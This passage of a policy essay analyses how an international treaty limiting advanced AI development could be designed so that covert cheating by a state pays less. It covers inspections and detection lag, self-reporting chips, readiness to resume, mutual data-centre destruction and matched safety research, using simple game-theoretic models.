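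But leaders don't always choose what is best for their countries. A government that let its rival cheat for years may be in serious political trouble, and Powell shows that a leader who expects victory to help them stay in office can prefer a war that the country would rather avoid. Suppose the country has a 60 percent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The leader gets 90 percent of the country's share if they stay in office and 10 percent if they lose power. If accepting a deal gives them a 40 percent chance of staying in office and winning a war would give them an 80 percent chance, they will refuse any deal that gives the country less than 85 percent of the prize. The other side would rather fight than give up more than 68 percent, so no deal is acceptable to both.

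AI could also make force seem less risky than it is. The security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues worried that it would shorten the time for decisions, make war less politically damaging and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. A president who would never order bombers over China might approve a cyberattack on a data centre, especially if advisers said nobody would die. The Chinese government would then have to decide quickly whether the attack was limited to AI or was the start of a larger war.

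Analysts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and colleagues are among those who consider it most likely, and Burdette and colleagues among those who consider it least likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, describes the risk as significant, mainly because of commitment problems. For an AI limit, the risk probably depends less on whether cheating happens than on how much time the honest side thinks it has left when it discovers the cheating.

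## Which agreement terms make undetected cheating pay less?

A treaty can change how long cheating stays hidden, how quickly the other side can respond, how fast a covert program advances, how much its lead is worth, and how much a government gains by complying. Many terms that improve one of these make another worse.

### Finding cheating sooner

In 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

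The Soviet Union had a reason to refuse, because inspections also create opportunities for spying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Access that proves a state is complying may also show its rival how to attack it. Suppose inspectors need a 60 percent chance of catching a violation each year to deter cheating, but any access that gives them more than a 40 percent chance also reveals enough to make an attack tempting. No level of inspection would then be acceptable to both sides. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this security risk.

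Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, and the CIA was reportedly using inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Coe and Vaynman think Saddam obstructed the inspections to protect himself. They reject the common explanation that he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq had banned weapons.

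Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them in its own factories. It later devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a missile plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing except violations, even if cheating would quickly produce a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the honest side would learn of the cheating at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a treaty, so signing would leave it no worse off. But an AI limit could slow the honest side's response, for example by breaking up its research teams.

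An AI data centre may be harder to screen than a missile plant because the same chips can run commercial products, permitted research and military work. Daley warns that records of their use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. A government that fears this will share less data, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty can then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can worsen the problem, because software that detects a forbidden training run may also reveal a laboratory's development schedule.

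Daley suggests monitoring that lets the inspected side check exactly what information inspectors collect and keep, but considers it unproven against a hostile state. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a limit on developing superintelligence could work even if the trade-off between transparency and security isn't ideal. The least revealing check may be confirming that the chips are switched off. MIRI calls this technically straightforward but costly, since nobody can use the chips.

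Inspectors also have to detect a training run before it finishes. If they find it after the cheater has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning", in Daley's words. Because the time available to respond shrinks during a pause, Gan suggests tightening the detection deadline over time.

### Chips that report on themselves

In *Part III* of a series on AI hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose sealing a small extra processor in with each AI chip. This processor could block forbidden uses and could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used without giving inspectors unrestricted access to the data centre.

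They argue that fast verification would make a large lead harder to build, because the other side could resume racing almost as soon as the first side cheated. In their model, the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Complying is better than cheating if:

```
value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning  <  1
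```

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating isn't worthwhile as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 74 percent. That threshold falls to 56 percent if winning is worth 2, and to 44 percent if it is worth 2.5. In the last case, cheating would be worthwhile even if instant detection left the cheater with only a 50 percent chance of winning.

Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement to be more stable if chips only report violations than if they enforce the rules. With enforcement, a state that secretly learned to unlock its chips could race while its rival's chips were still locked. With reporting alone, both sides could restart immediately, though this would also make a collapse of the agreement more sudden.

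These processors wouldn't help against a covert program that used older or smuggled chips without them. They would work better against tampering at the factory. If 1,000 new devices were compromised and inspectors took apart one new device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device. With 10,000 compromised devices, they would almost certainly find one.

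### Being ready to resume

Keeping research teams together and chips ready to use shortens the response delay, but it also gives a cheater more resources, as spare factory capacity does.

Tom Davidson raised this objection to Plan A in an essay for Forethought, comparing the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. The world's computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also immediately use any published algorithms that the treaty had banned as too dangerous.

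Suppose that in the earlier timeline, idle chips cut the response delay from six months to one but also cut the conversion time from 24 months to 12. The response window would shrink from 18 months to 11, even though the honest side could respond much faster.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, stockpiling huge numbers of them could create the danger the treaty was meant to avoid.

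Keeping people and plans ready, but no spare chips, would avoid some of this problem. The honest side would restart more slowly, but a cheater would have fewer chips to use. The cheater would still have a research team ready for a covert program, so inspectors would need to know what that team was doing.

### Slowing a covert program

In Gan's main example, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Gan estimates that it would take 13.3 months if the follower's research capacity grew half as fast, perhaps because of limits on chips. It would take 14.9 months if tighter security halved the rate at which the follower copied the leader's advances.

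Limiting chips looks better over a longer pause. Gan's equations imply that halving the rate of copying would extend the agreement from month 18.9 to about month 23. Halving the growth in research capacity would extend it to about month 27, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for the follower to catch up. With the same slower growth, the agreement could last until about month 42 in a much longer pause. Slower copying gives the honest side more time at the start, while slower growth makes that time shrink more slowly.

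Plan A lets chips multiply and restricts new algorithms, because algorithms can leak. Davidson leans towards starting instead with a ban on building more chips, combined with slow progress in software. If that didn't work, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

Davidson acknowledges that improving AI with more chips is probably safer. Developers can then use large models that reason in readable text, while more efficient models might reason in a form people can't read. Davidson suggests making leaked software less useful by favouring methods that work only at large scale, or by designing it to run badly on a covert program's hardware.

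MIRI would also make it harder to test new methods on declared chips. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 operations would have to show the code to inspectors, who would check that it used only approved techniques. The MIRI author guesses that keeping the top 500 researchers away from frontier work would cut the pace of algorithmic progress to about a third.

### Making a lead smaller

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. A cheater's lead would then be only what it had discovered in secret, though public research would help it make those discoveries. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that data centres serving customers would stay private, so inspectors would have to make sure nobody used them for research.

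Governments could also run a supervised project, using only as many chips as a cheater could probably hide, to estimate what a covert one might have achieved. MIRI's author is unsure about the idea, sometimes comparing it to hiring people to test a company's security and sometimes to chasing "a ghost off of a cliff". Without such a project, inspectors would know less and less about a possible covert program over the years, but running one would mean governments doing some of the dangerous work they had agreed to stop.

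A supervised project could help set the inspectors' deadline, though it might miss an idea that a covert team discovered. It could also reduce the cheater's lead if both governments received the results. If a covert program got 12 months ahead of the frozen frontier and the supervised project got nine months ahead, the lead would be only three months. But spies would have a strong reason to steal those results, and a successful theft could give a covert program nine months of progress at once.

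### Can a lead be handed back?

A cartel member that cheats can later repay its profits and give back the sales it took from other members. A government caught cheating on an AI limit could surrender its chips, but it couldn't give up what its researchers had learned, and no one could be sure it had handed over every copy of its model.

Plan A relies instead on the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, under similar American control. The other side would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots to keep it from quickly rebuilding. Davidson thinks these could amount to most of the physical economy.

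Davidson warns that the attack wouldn't remove the cheater's lead if the cheater had already copied its model and methods elsewhere. The attack could even help the cheater. In Plan A's version of 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent, but the United States has 80 percent of the chips in storage and China has 8 percent. If only the stored chips survived, China's computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth. China would therefore have good reason not to carry out its threat if the United States cheated.

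The arrangement also becomes harder to manage when more than two countries have advanced AI. If China alone could reach some European data centres, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them. One critic of the AI Futures Project plan objects that it gives plenty of detail about this mutual threat but almost none about how the parties would make decisions.

Because a government caught cheating can't give back the knowledge it gained, a treaty could require it to share its AI model, code and research records with the other side. In the earlier model with a permanent lead and a 10 percent discount rate, eliminating half the lead this way would raise the permitted detection lag from 1.64 years to about 2.7 years, and eliminating 90 percent would raise it to about 5.5 years.

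Requiring a cheater to share what it gained would restore the balance between the two sides, but it would not restore the freeze on frontier AI, since both would now have the forbidden model. The honest side also couldn't be sure that it had received everything, and a cheater with a decisive lead could refuse to share.

Aarne and Petrie consider having chips block a new model from running until others have a copy. This would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the copies, and it wouldn't work on hidden chips. They also describe a milder threat than destruction, in which each bloc could switch off much of the other's computing power.

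### Making compliance worth more

Gan gives matched safety research as an example of a term that makes compliance more valuable. The follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe in a compliant 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

Gan reduces the 10 percent risk assumed in the main example by roughly the same proportion, to 6.8 percent. Complying is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each side can afford to pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable response window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

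This benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than about 27 percent. Inspectors would also have to distinguish safety work from research that makes models more capable. The exact dates are not very reliable, since changing an invented payoff by 0.1 adds more than six months. Matched safety research might still be worthwhile if it makes an accident less likely.

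A government also has more reason to comply if it likes its position under the treaty. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Davidson worries about the risk of giving China a better deal. Plan A would let China nearly match the United States in chips and algorithms, which would leave China much stronger if the deal collapsed.

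Aarne and Petrie expect the leading country to prefer a narrower promise, such as a verified commitment not to develop technology that threatens other countries' nuclear deterrents. The trailing country might reasonably refuse, because it could be too far behind to negotiate better terms by the time someone invented a threat the agreement didn't cover.

### Which terms address a lasting lead?

Most of the proposed terms buy time or change incentives without making a lead fade.

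| Term | What it improves | Does it make a lead less lasting? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip accounting | Detection lag | No | They can expose military and commercial secrets |
| Chips that report their use | Detection lag | No | Hidden older chips wouldn't have the device |
| Readiness to resume | Response delay | No | Idle chips also help a cheater |
| Slower chip growth | Conversion time | No | Progress may depend on less readable models |
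| Tighter security for algorithms | Conversion time | No, it may make a lead last longer | The honest side finds it harder to catch up |
| Public research | Size and durability of the lead | Yes, if the cheater's work becomes public too | It helps covert programs |
| Mutual destruction of data centres | Gain from cheating | Only for the part that depends on chips | The cheater keeps copies of its model |
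| Supervised project | Estimate of the conversion time | Only if both sides share the results | The project may itself be dangerous |
| Handing over the secret model | Durability of the lead | Yes | Nobody can prove that the handover is complete |
| Matched safety research | Gain from complying | No | Its effect depends on invented payoffs |

In the earlier model, a very patient government complied only if the other side would detect cheating within two years. Halving the speed at which a covert program builds its lead would double that limit to four years. Making compliance worth 11 a year instead of 10 would raise it to 2.4 years. If the lead eroded after discovery, there would be no fixed limit for a patient government, as long as the lead hadn't become decisive first.

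The best time to share research may be after one side discovers that the other has cheated. Until then, tight security around research would slow a covert program. After the discovery, sharing the cheater's methods would help the honest side catch up, but the treaty would need to include a way to obtain those methods from a government that had already violated it.
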